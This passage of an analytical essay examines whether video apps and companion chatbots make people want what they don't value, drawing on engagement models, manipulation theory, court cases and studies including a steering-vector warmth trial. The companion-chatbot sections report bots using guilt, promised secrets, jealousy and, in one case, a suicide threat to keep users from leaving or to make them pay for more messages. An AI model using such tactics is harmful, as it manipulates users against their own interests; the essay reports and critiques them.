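In each line, the first term covers the clips Ruth is glad to watch, and the second covers those her impulsive self adds after she has had enough. If v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, she wants ten clips on average and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in all. Now the company makes the clips more moreish and changes nothing else.

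| Moreishness (p) | Clips she wants | Extra clips | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | She stays away | – | 0 | 0 |

Each step down the table except the last looks like an improvement to the company. Sessions are longest when p is five-sixths, and at that point Ruth gets no net benefit from the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises watch time leaves the user with a welfare of exactly zero. Any further increase would make a visit worse than staying away, so her reflective self stops opening the app. This fits the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly announces that she is deleting her account.

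Longer sessions can also leave Ruth better off. Say the company finds better clips, with no moreishness, so that her interest lasts for 15 of them and each is worth about 1.53 to her. Her sessions are again 15 clips long, but her welfare is now about 8. The company's records would look the same in both cases. Catchier clips can also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.4 × p, Ruth's welfare rises from 5 to a peak of 6 when p is a half, then falls to 0 at a p of about 0.9, where her sessions are longest. Some appeal to her impulsive self does her good, but the company can't tell from watch time when it has gone too far.

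The model doesn't show that any actual app has gone too far. Like Bernheim and Rangel's model, it treats the calmer self's preferences as the real ones, which Becker and Murphy would not accept. It also makes the favorable assumption that the user can predict how her visits will go. If Ruth underestimated the app, she would still open it at a p of 0.9, watch 19 clips on average and end each night 4 worse off.

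This is a problem for the fourth view if it relies on bad motives, because the well-meaning company in the model produces the same tired user as a cynical one would. Supporters can answer that the process that shaped the craving discredits it, since the company retained whatever kept people using the product and never found out whether it helped them.

### Exploitation

Some business ethicists think that companies that build social media in this way also exploit their users. They start from the philosopher Allen Wood's definition of exploiting someone as using her for your own ends by playing on a weakness. That isn't always wrong, since nobody blames a basketball player for exploiting a defender's lapse of attention, but it is wrong when it also disrespects the person.

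These critics think the disrespect lies in how the feed adapts to its user. A cigarette doesn't change to suit the smoker, but the video app's software uses the record of what Ruth has watched to choose the clips most likely to keep her watching, so each evening she helps make the app harder for her to put down. A paternalist at least considers her interests, even if he thinks he understands them better than she does, but her interests play no part when software selects clips only for watch time.

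They also argue that social media is hard to avoid. A former heroin user can stay away from the places where he used to take the drug, but few people can hold down a job without a phone or a computer, and each use of one may remind them of the feed. To the objection that social media does some good, they reply that people could keep in touch with distant friends without streaks or endless feeds.

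How a company earns its money matters here. A tobacco firm earns the same from a packet whether the customer smokes it or throws it away, but a video app funded by advertising earns only while people watch. Ruth's companion falls between the two. She would pay its subscription whether or not she talked to it, but the company also caps her daily messages and sells a plan that lifts the cap, so it can make money from her wish for more messages.

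None of this yet shows that the craving misleads her. A salesman who plays on a customer's vanity may sell him a coat that he wears happily for ten years. The customer has reason to complain about the salesman even though the coat is good.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, bring the complaint closer to what the person wants by locating the harm in how she reaches decisions. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which removes options, both work in the open.

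In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum discuss messages Uber has sent to drivers who were trying to log off. One told a driver that he was $10 short of making $330. The figure is arbitrary, but the message relies on people's dislike of leaving a goal unfinished. The paper also cites a newspaper report of a leaked Facebook document, according to which the company could tell from teenagers' activity when they felt insecure or worthless. Facebook called the report misleading and said that it did not offer tools for targeting advertisements based on people's emotional states.

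Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation does harm even when it leaves the person better off. They imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all his life and wakes up one day to find it gone. He would be pleased, but he might also be confused and suspicious because he wouldn't know why he had changed. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better. They accept that a large enough benefit could justify the harm, as when manipulating someone is the only way to save her life.

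Susser and colleagues hold that an influence the person knows about is no longer manipulation, strictly speaking, because she can allow for it as she does for the weather or her friends' opinions. Origin information would then be a direct remedy, since telling Ruth how the app times its notifications would reveal the influence. They don't think a notice alone would be enough, however, because she would need to understand who was influencing her, how and why.

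Much of what keeps Ruth watching, however, is in plain view. She can see that the feed has no end and that the next clip starts by itself. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation often happens openly, as in a guilt trip, where a daughter may know exactly what her mother is doing and still give in. He admits that the hidden-influence view solves a real puzzle. If a person sees the influence and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Secrecy seemed to explain how manipulation could be wrong without being coercion.

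Klenk fills the gap with carelessness. He defines manipulation, roughly, as influence by someone who doesn't care whether it shows the other person a good reason to do what the influencer wants. This describes the engineers' tests rather well. The engineers keep autoplay because it lengthens sessions, and would keep it whether people stayed out of delight or inertia. On Klenk's definition, telling Ruth about autoplay would not by itself end the manipulation, because her knowing about it would not make the company any less careless.

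### Evidence about the pull, and a dislike of being steered

The fourth view combines two claims. The first is that a designer's aim is evidence about the craving. Suppose a company tries 100 changes to its feed. Twenty lengthen sessions because they bring people better clips, thirty because they make the feed harder to leave, and the rest have no effect. The company keeps the fifty that lengthen sessions. If Ruth learns how it chose, she knows that any change it kept lengthens sessions, but the chance that it does so by bringing people better clips is only 20 in 50. Had the company asked people the next morning whether they were glad they had stayed, it might have kept only the twenty.

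So when she learns the company's aim, she should stop treating the strength of the pull as a sign that the videos are good. As with sensitization, the aim doesn't show that they are bad. She would learn more from two weeks of notes on how she feels at one in the morning than from any fact about the company.

The other claim is that many people object to being steered in itself, apart from its effects. Suppose two feeds show Ruth the same clips in the same order. Engineers chose the order of the first to keep her watching, while the order of the second came up by chance. She enjoys both equally, stays equally long and sleeps equally badly. She knows all this, so she can't learn anything more from the designers' aim. If she still minds the first feed more than the second, she minds the steering itself.

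Many people who want to run their own lives would object to a craving that a product was designed to create, and they might stop endorsing it for that reason alone. But this reason applies only to people with that aim, and its force depends on what running their own lives means to them. Someone who enjoys letting a skilled thriller writer hold their attention may feel the same about a skillfully designed feed.

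### What defenders of the product can say

Every seller wants customers to come back. In a discussion that American Compass published, one speaker says that writers try to lure people on to the next sentence and the next page, and that Facebook does much the same with a new feature. This is a fair reason not to treat the wish for repeat customers as sinister in itself. The comparison is weaker on method, because a novelist writes one finite book for everybody and can't watch a reader's attention flag on page 90 and replace page 91 before he gets there. Kleinberg and colleagues draw a similar contrast between restaurants, which know what is in their food and change their menus slowly, and online platforms, which choose from an enormous and growing stock of content without knowing what any of it does for people. These are differences of degree, so the fourth view doesn't give a sharp line between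 a page-turner and a feed.

Defenders can also say that intent doesn't settle whether the user gains, and the model supports this. Ruth is better off if a company finds better clips and worse off if it misreads her watch time, whether the company is greedy or kind. The same techniques can also serve ends that people already have. If Ruth were learning Portuguese, a course with daily reminders and a streak counter might keep her at it, and she might be grateful. Eyal asks designers to consider whether they would use the product themselves and whether it materially improves people's lives. Only the second question matters to Ruth, and an honest designer can get the answer wrong.

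Some users like the product and say so. About a quarter of the students in the survey that Cosmos Institute cites had not tried to cut down on their phones, and those who had may still value most of what they do there. A critic could suspect that the product has shaped their approval along with their craving, as Parfit's improved drug would, but the same suspicion would apply to good changes. If a user understands how the feed works, has considered what she loses by using it and still approves, she has already taken the evidence about the designer's aim into account, and other people's dislike of being steered doesn't show that she shares it. This could be true of Ruth and her companion. It would be harder to believe if she had approved of it only in the middle of a conversation, or after one of the farewell messages that some companion apps use to delay a user's departure.

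### What the courts have found

American courts have considered compulsive design as a question of harm and reasonable care, particularly toward children. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) describes the first such case to reach a verdict. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman the court identified as Kaley, said that her addiction to these platforms began in childhood and made her mental health worse. In March 2026, after a five-week trial in Los Angeles, the jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial for undisclosed sums.

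Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a company can be negligent without intending to addict anyone. Punitive damages are meant to punish, which suggests that these jurors saw something worse than an oversight. Either way, they were deciding about one person's injury and weren't asked whether her wish to use the apps was really her own.

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields companies from liability for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and the companies repeatedly objected that the evidence was straying into content. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, design and content can't be fully separated, because the effect of autoplay depends on how much each clip makes the viewer want another.

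Meta responded to the verdict by saying that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube said it is a video-sharing and streaming service, not a social media platform. The trial judge refused both companies' requests for a new trial in early June. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube followed within a week. Both appeals still appear to be pending. Meta has also said it will appeal a $375 million verdict in New Mexico, where a jury found, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, that its platforms harm children's mental health and safety.

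The larger case was settled in August 2026, so no court decided whether Meta had designed addictive products for children, as the states alleged. ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) and Bomey's *Meta agrees to massive settlement with states over child safety* (2026) both report the claim as an allegation. Meta's *Our Agreement with Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) puts the cost at about $18 billion over ten years, about 30 per cent of which depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting limits and making payments of their own. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gives a lower figure. Meta presents the agreement as an extension of what it was already doing for teenagers, and urges its rivals to join, saying that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another.

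The judge approved the terms the day after Meta announced them. Users under 18 in the participating states get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, which they can lift only with a parent's permission, and prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use. They will be able to turn off autoplay, so that the next video needs a tap or a swipe, and to choose a feed that Meta's recommendation software has not personalised. Several of these terms give the reflective self in the model the turn she needs between one clip and the next. By default, the apps also shut teenagers out from midnight until six, except for direct messages. Ruth's block also starts at midnight, but she is 41 and can lift it without anyone's permission.

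## Do apps and companion chatbots make people want what they do not value?

When Ruth asks how to lift the midnight block, an assistant could tell her that the app's makers created the wish she is acting on. That helps her only if the app did create the wish and she doesn't value what she gets from it. She may watch mainly because she can't sleep after an evening shift, or she may value what the app gives her, as people value plenty of tastes they owe to a good product. Evidence for the claim has to show both that a product makes people want something and that they don't value it. Most studies give good evidence on one of these points and weak evidence on the other.

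### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested whether people value the time they spend on apps. In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then made two offers, each to randomly chosen participants.

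One offer was a lock that let participants set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day. In most cases they could not override the limit on the spot, and nobody paid them to use it. Over twelve weeks, people with the lock spent 22 minutes (16 per cent) less per day on the six apps than people without it. Seventy-eight per cent set limits tight enough to cut off their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' use of the lock, which they would have no reason to do if they expected to stick to their own plans.

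The other offer paid participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. This fits Becker and Murphy's model, in which past use increases later use.

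Another result fits that model badly. Participants heard about the payments three weeks in advance, and a consistent planner would have started cutting down at once, like a smoker who expects a price rise. Allcott and colleagues found only about 12 per cent of the early reduction that such planning implies, and possibly none. Yet participants correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended, so they understood that current use affects later use but hardly acted on it.

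Allcott and colleagues say that someone has a self-control problem if she uses more today than she would have chosen in advance. To estimate how much use this problem causes, they assumed that the lock removed it entirely, which gives the 22 minutes. But using an app less today also weakens the habit, so the reduction should grow over time. In their model it reaches 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of all use. The 22 minutes come directly from the experiment, but the extra 26 depend on assumptions about how habits fade.

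Individuals varied widely around the 48-minute average. *Digital addiction* (2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, reports that the figure was under 10 minutes for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how long they spent on their phones. An assistant that told every user that a third of their scrolling was a failure of self-control would be badly wrong about a large minority.

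People who overuse a product may also get a lot out of it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of these self-control problems at roughly $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. They cite estimates that single platforms give Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. Participants who were paid to cut down reported better concentration and less distraction, but no reliable change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

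### Did the design do it?

The experiment is much weaker evidence that product design created the unwanted use, because everyone had the same feeds, autoplay and notifications. The six apps also included web browsers, which have no endless feed of their own. A habit of checking football scores could produce the same results as a habit that engineers deliberately built.

Like Kleinberg and colleagues, Allcott and colleagues note that a feature can lengthen sessions by entertaining people or by making it harder for them to stop, and they call for more research to tell the two apart.

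People can also want to use a platform they don't value because other people use it. Bursztyn and colleagues found that some people stay on a platform they would prefer didn't exist, because leaving by themselves would mean missing out. A student in this position may have excellent self-control and would move elsewhere if her friends did, so a lecture on infinite scroll wouldn't address her reason for staying.

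No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, and the 2026 brief uses the same 2020 data, collected in the first months of the pandemic from adults who chose to join. Weighting the sample to resemble the American population increased the estimated effect of self-control problems. The surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched the screen time they called ideal, and the lock would probably have had less effect without that help. Short videos have spread since 2020, and TikTok was not among the six apps, so the estimate may be too low for Ruth's feed, though nobody has shown that it is.

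### A month with a warm chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied the chatbot itself to test whether talking to a warm one for a month makes people want it more while they like it less. The researchers started with Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and alter. They used training examples to find a direction in the model's internal activity that goes with relationship-seeking replies, which contain jokes, displays of emotion, personal confidences and claims to have lived through things.

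Adding this direction, which researchers call a steering vector, to the model's activity makes its replies warmer, and subtracting it makes them colder and more formal. Kirk and colleagues used it to set warmth at five levels, from −1 to +1. The method also prevented participants from undoing the treatment by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. Each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their personal lives and half debated government policy, and half had a version that remembered earlier chats. The researchers assigned the versions and topics at random. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

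The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. Scores run from 0 to 100 except where the table says otherwise.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Fell for warm models, rose for cold ones |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not reliable) | No reliable difference in trend |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster for warm |
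| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster for warm |
| Interest in future AI companionship | +5.8 | Allows for interest at the start |
| Choosing to say goodbye at the end | Not reliable | Measured once |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | Allows for health at the start |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (not reliable) | Allows for health at the start |

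Participants rated warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same weeks, people who talked to warm models became sadder at parting and ended up more interested in AI companionship. A single session had no reliable effect on that interest a month later. People found a model set at +0.5 for warmth more appealing than one set at +1, and grew more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial models on the same scale, and the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3. So even a general-purpose assistant like the one Ruth consults may be warm enough to have some of this effect.

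Warmth gave people a small lift in mood right after a chat, but the lift shrank over the weeks. It did not improve their scores on questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. People who discussed their personal lives ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. They were about as well as people who had only one session, so they may have missed out on a benefit rather than been harmed. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the four-week trial or the single session, so this comparison is only suggestive.

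### What sadness at parting measures

Kirk and colleagues describe their results as a split between "liking" and "wanting". They measured liking directly, by asking how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting by how much people agreed with one statement: "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

This sadness is different from the pull that Robinson and Berridge call "wanting". Someone can be sad on the last day of a holiday without feeling any urge to book another, and a smoker can feel a strong pull at a loading door without being sad. One questionnaire item, on whether people wished they could talk to the chatbot between sessions, was closer to wanting. Kirk and colleagues combined it with an item on using the chatbot's advice, and warm models raised the combined score by less than 3 points. The rise in sadness also came mostly in the final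 week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good.

Behaviour would be better evidence, but there is little of it. Participants attended scheduled, paid sessions, so the study did not measure how often they would have opened the chatbot unprompted. Their only free choice was whether to stop at once at the end or spend extra time saying goodbye. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and the odds ratio that Kirk and colleagues report implies a rate of about 28 per cent in the single-session group. Moderately warm models had the highest rate, but the rate for warm models as a whole was not reliably higher than for cold ones.

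The most quoted figure from the trial also needs careful interpretation. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell over the month.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They regard the 23 per cent of participants who grew sadder while liking the chatbot less as showing signs of dependency. But sadness rose for 68 per cent of participants and liking fell for 41 per cent, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28 per cent (0.68 × 0.41) would have shown both by chance. The actual share was lower, which means that sadness and liking tended to move together in this sample. Some people did grow sadder while liking the chatbot less, but the size of that group is no evidence of a process that makes liking fall as sadness rises.

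The comparison between warm and cold models is stronger evidence because people were randomly assigned to them. Kirk and colleagues estimate one extra person with the dependency pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one. Based on their odds ratio, roughly 25 in 100 people showed the pattern with warm models and 21 in 100 with cold ones, so most of those who showed it with warm models would have shown it anyway. The effect was larger when warmth and personal topics were combined, with one extra case for every 11 people compared with cold models and policy debates. Ruth's companion is also warm and talks about personal topics.

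More interest in AI companionship doesn't show that people want something they don't value, either. Someone who tries a thing for a month and finds it worthwhile will also be more interested in it afterward. Friendships also lose their early excitement while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues answer that people also felt less understood as the weeks went by, which one wouldn't expect of a deepening friendship. This is a good reply, but the researchers never asked participants whether they approved of their own growing interest, which is what matters on the second view.

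### Staying after saying goodbye

Julian De Freitas of the Harvard Business School AI Institute and his colleagues studied how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each of six apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye. Two people read each reply and noted whether it used emotional pressure, such as hinting at an untold secret, complaining of neglect or ignoring the goodbye.

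More than a third of the apps' replies to users' goodbyes were manipulative, according to a summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026). The coders found such tactics in 59 per cent of replies on PolyBuzz, 13.5 per cent on Chai and none on Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing. Someone would need to know which companion Ruth uses before telling her that its makers tuned it to hold on to her.

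De Freitas and his colleagues then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults. In one, participants chatted with a companion for fifteen minutes, sent a farewell, and received either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or keep chatting. After a polite goodbye, people sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for sixteen seconds. After a reply promising one more thing before they left, they sent 3.6 more messages and stayed for about a minute and a half. The reply worked equally well after a five-minute chat, so its effect did not depend on a bond between the user and the companion.

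The participants' ratings suggest that curiosity explained the effect of the promised secret and anger explained many of the extra messages after the more aggressive replies, while enjoyment explained neither. When De Freitas and his colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, they found that three-quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving, and that many had carried on out of politeness.

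This is the clearest case in the chatbot research of a design feature that changes what people do without giving them something they enjoy. But it is a poor example of a craving. Someone who sends another message to tell a chatbot off does not want more of the chatbot, and even curious users wanted only to hear one particular thing. The experiments show a change in behaviour that lasts a minute or two, and the idea that many such minutes add up to a lasting want is a guess.

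Noticing the tactic seems to help. HBS AI Institute reports that curiosity was less likely to keep people on the app when they perceived a manipulative intent, although the summary doesn't give the size of the difference. In another experiment, participants who read a needy or coercive farewell said they would be more inclined to stop using the app. But those who read the promise of one more thing, the tactic that had kept people longest, were no more inclined to leave than those who read a neutral reply.

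### What users of companions describe

People who have used a companion chatbot for months can describe behavior that a fifteen-minute chat would not reveal. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat logs. Their companions ended nearly every message with a question. They also sent messages that expressed loneliness or jealousy, or doubted the user's love. One woman who wanted to break up with her companion received a message from it threatening suicide.

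Another woman's account is relevant to Ruth's question about the paid plan. Her companion would pick quarrels and then block her, and she had to win it back. The arguments used up her free messages much faster than ordinary conversation did, and then she had to pay for more. If Ruth keeps reaching her cap for a similar reason, she may want the quarrel to end, and the larger plan would only prolong it.

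Chen and Hiniker conclude that makers design companions to hold on to users. Their evidence supports a more modest claim, that the companions' messages hold on to some users. The companion that threatened suicide was a character another user had written, based on a figure in a novel who has a mental illness. Several of the others were general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Six of the 16 participants had ended the relationship by the time of the interview, so leaving was possible. Because the sample was small and the researchers found some participants through their public posts, the study can show that the effect occurs but not how common it is.

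In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 8,207 exchanges between people and companion chatbots from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. The model labelled the role each chatbot played, most often friend or romantic partner. It also looked for six signs of behavioural addiction, including using the chatbot to manage one's mood, feeling anxious without it and failing to quit.

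Mood management was the most common sign, and appeared in 38 per cent of exchanges where the companion acted as a romantic partner. Disruption to daily life was more common where the companion acted as a coach (25 per cent) or a guardian (19 per cent), which is surprising because these roles look the most practical. Perhaps people who ask a chatbot for advice about their lives are more likely to write about how their lives are going.

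These percentages describe posts, and nobody diagnosed the people who wrote them. The criteria are also easy to meet. One user sent a companion a picture of a burrito and was left blushing and distracted at work, which Agarwal and colleagues count as two signs of addiction. Most people who call a friend after a bad day are also managing their mood. By Agarwal and colleagues' definitions, Ruth would show at least one sign whether or not her companion helped her.

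### People who value their companions

The same Reddit posts contain slightly more reports of benefit than of harm, 11,245 against 10,852. People wrote about emotional support, company and help with practical tasks. One person credited a companion chatbot with helping them eat and keep up with their medication during an eating disorder.

Chen and Hiniker cite a 2026 paper by De Freitas and colleagues that found that AI companions reduce loneliness. Kirk and colleagues found no effect on loneliness after a month, but the two results may not conflict. The participants in the Kirk study were members of the public who talked to a chatbot because it was part of the study, and only 4 per cent had been using AI daily for company or emotional support. Someone who seeks out a companion because she is lonely has more to gain, though she may also have more to lose. Chen and Hiniker mention a randomised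 trial in which, for some groups, investing in a companion took time and energy away from relationships with other people.

Some users know that their companion is software and still endorse the relationship. One man told Chen and Hiniker that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but that her messages still moved him deeply. Another participant, who is autistic, paid $40 because talking to his companion helped his mental health, and he thought the money was well spent. But he had also tried to leave the platform, and went back because the companions' moving faces were so lifelike. He seems to value his companion and also to feel a pull he would rather not act on. An assistant would therefore be wrong either to attribute his whole attachment to the product or to take all of it at face value.

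De Freitas has argued that attachment science is the right framework for these bonds, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. If so, any attachment may bring distress at parting. Ruth can't judge from that distress whether this particular attachment is worth having.

### Signs in one person's case

These averages don't show whether the claim is true of Ruth. To find out whether she values the extra watching, she could write down before she leaves for work how long she would like to watch videos that night, then compare that with how long she watched. One late night means little, but if she overshoots by an hour on most nights and wishes the next day that she hadn't, she is probably among those with a large self-control problem.

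Ruth can also use the midnight block as a test. Allcott and colleagues gave some participants a lock they could lift only after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. They reasoned that if temptation fades quickly, waiting brings people's decisions closer to the ones they would have made in advance. If Ruth asks for the block to be lifted and no longer cares twenty minutes later, the wish was probably a passing temptation. If she still wants it lifted the following afternoon, the block may just be set too early for someone who works evenings.

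To test whether the app's design is responsible, she could turn off autoplay and notifications for a fortnight and keep the rest of her evening the same. If she then watches much less and doesn't miss it, those features were probably creating part of her desire to watch. If she watches as much as before, she probably wants the videos themselves or is watching because she is awake. Comparing working nights with nights off would help separate these two explanations. Long sessions that happen only after a shift suggest that her working hours matter more than the app's design.

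She could silence the companion's notifications and see whether she still wants to talk to it after a lonely shift. If she doesn't, the notifications were probably causing much of her desire to talk to it. It would also count against the companion if she had been calling her sister less since she started using it, or if she looked forward to the conversations less each month but found it harder to skip one.

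Before she pays for the larger plan, she could reread her chats from the last few evenings when she reached the message cap and find where she first said goodnight. If most of her messages came after that, in reply to the chatbot's questions or complaints, she has good reason to doubt that she wants more messages. But if she reached the cap in the middle of conversations she still remembers with pleasure, she may well value what the company is charging for, and its designers probably didn't create her wish for more.

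## Does learning how a product was designed change what people want?

Ruth would learn something about her own wants from two weeks without autoplay, but an assistant could tell her in a minute why the app has it. Researchers have mostly tested the effect of such facts through exposé messages, which are texts or lessons showing how companies design or market a product to drive its use. The subjects are usually American teenagers and the topic is usually junk food, but the method comes from an anti-smoking campaign.

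### Tobacco and the "truth" campaign

The "truth" anti-smoking campaign began in Florida in 1998 and went national in 2000. Older campaigns had warned teenagers about their health, but "truth" showed them how tobacco companies recruited smokers and misled the public. Christopher Bryan, a behavioural scientist who later applied the idea to junk food, called it the first time anyone had presented not smoking as rebellious (The Counter, *Teen rebels reject junk food*).

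The best-known estimate of the "truth" antismoking campaign's effect comes from *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2005). Between 1999 and 2002, the share of American students in grades 8, 10 and 12 who smoked fell from 25.3 to 18.0 per cent. Some television markets showed far more of the advertisements than others, and smoking fell faster where exposure was heavier. Farrelly and colleagues attributed about 22 per cent of the national fall, or 1.6 of the 7.3 points, to the campaign. In 2009, Farrelly and others used yearly interviews with the same group of young people to estimate that the campaign had kept about 450,000 young people nationwide from starting to smoke by 2004.

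The television markets were not randomly assigned, though. Cigarette prices rose in the same years, and several states ran their own campaigns. The researchers adjusted for differences between markets, but only those they had measured. The advertisements also mixed origin information with health warnings. In one of the most famous, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters, one for each American killed by smoking in a day. Viewers could learn from it that the company was callous and that cigarettes were deadly.

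These estimates concern behaviour, largely that of people who had not yet started smoking and so had no craving to disown. The campaign is fairly good evidence that an exposé can help stop some people from acquiring a want, but not that it can weaken one that Ruth has had for nineteen years.

### An exposé about snacks

In *Harnessing adolescent values to motivate healthier eating* (2016), Bryan, Yeager and colleagues randomly assigned more than 500 eighth graders, aged thirteen or fourteen, to one of three groups over two years. One group read an exposé, another read ordinary nutrition advice, and the third read either nothing or something unrelated to food.

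Scientific American's *A Surprising New Way to Encourage Healthy Eating* describes an exposé in which eighth graders read that food companies formulate snacks to be addictive, make them look healthier than they are, and aim their advertising at children and disadvantaged people. Pictures showed the executives as middle-aged men in suits who wouldn't want to eat their own products. Quotations from older students expressed anger, and the eighth graders wrote down how they would fight back.

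A day later, each student chose one drink and two snacks from a mixed selection. They had no reason to connect this with the reading, because their principal had announced weeks before that everyone would get a snack as a reward for finishing the state examinations. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago business school where Bryan then taught, reports that the exposé raised the share choosing water over a sugary drink by 7 percentage points, and the share swapping at least one unhealthy snack for a healthier one by 11 points. The students also saw healthy eating as more consistent with their values and more likely to win them respect. The experiment therefore measured behaviour and something close to endorsement, but only for a single snack on one day.

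In 2019 Bryan, David Yeager and Cintia Hinojosa published a longer study of more than 360 eighth graders at a suburban school in Texas. Half studied a conventional health curriculum, while the other half read the exposé and then "vandalised" real advertisements to make them true. On a picture of the rapper Drake promoting Sprite, one student wrote that he was doing it for money. The school gave the researchers a log of every student's cafeteria purchases for the year.

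Chicago Booth's *New study finds simple way to inoculate teens against junk food marketing* reports that boys in the exposé group bought 31 per cent fewer unhealthy drinks and snacks a day than boys in the other group over the following three months. This is the best behavioural result in the literature on exposés, because it comes from till records rather than memory and covers long enough for the novelty of a lesson to wear off. But it comes from only one school, and the records don't cover what the boys ate at home or bought on the way there.

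The girls' results are harder to interpret. The researchers measured gut reactions with a type of test that briefly shows an image, then an unfamiliar symbol, and asks how pleasant the symbol is. People who dislike the image tend to rate the symbol as less pleasant. The exposé made gut reactions to junk food marketing more negative in both girls and boys, and the change lasted for the three months. Yet girls in the two groups bought similar things. Science News Explores' *Youthful rebellion leads some teens to eat better* reports that girls in both groups cut back slightly on unhealthy food, whereas boys who had the nutrition lesson kept buying as they had before.

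Perhaps neither lesson did much for the girls, or perhaps both worked. The 2019 study can't settle this because it had no group without a lesson. Bryan and his colleagues suspect that the health lesson influenced girls because it mentioned calories, which could trigger the pressure on them to be thin. A worse gut reaction to marketing also doesn't establish a weaker craving, since a girl can dislike a Sprite advertisement and still want a Sprite with her lunch.

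### The Spanish trial

The first attempt to repeat this elsewhere was much less encouraging. *Effects of a Values Alignment Intervention on the Improvement of Eating Habits*, a preprint from December 2025, describes a trial with 592 students aged 12 to 16 at three schools in Bizkaia, in northern Spain. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to either an exposé lesson adapted from Bryan's or a lesson on nutrition and digestion. Students answered questions about the past week's eating at the start, then one week and three months after the lesson.

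Each figure in the table is the exposé group's change from its starting point minus the nutrition group's change, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| Measure | After one week | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit and vegetables (servings a day) | +0.23 | −0.22 |
| Snacks and sugary drinks (servings a day) | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Healthy eating fits my values (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.14 |
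| Healthy eating is appealing (1 to 5) | −0.11 | +0.02 |

The exposé increased fruit and vegetable intake by about a quarter of a serving a day for a week, but by three months the group was eating slightly less than the comparison group. It did not change unhealthy food intake at any point. The abstract reports that healthy eating became more appealing, but the coefficients imply that its appeal fell slightly and later recovered.

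The students' sense that healthy eating suited their values lasted better than their healthy eating did. Similarly, after the article on nicotine, Ruth changed her mind about the craving but still went out to smoke.

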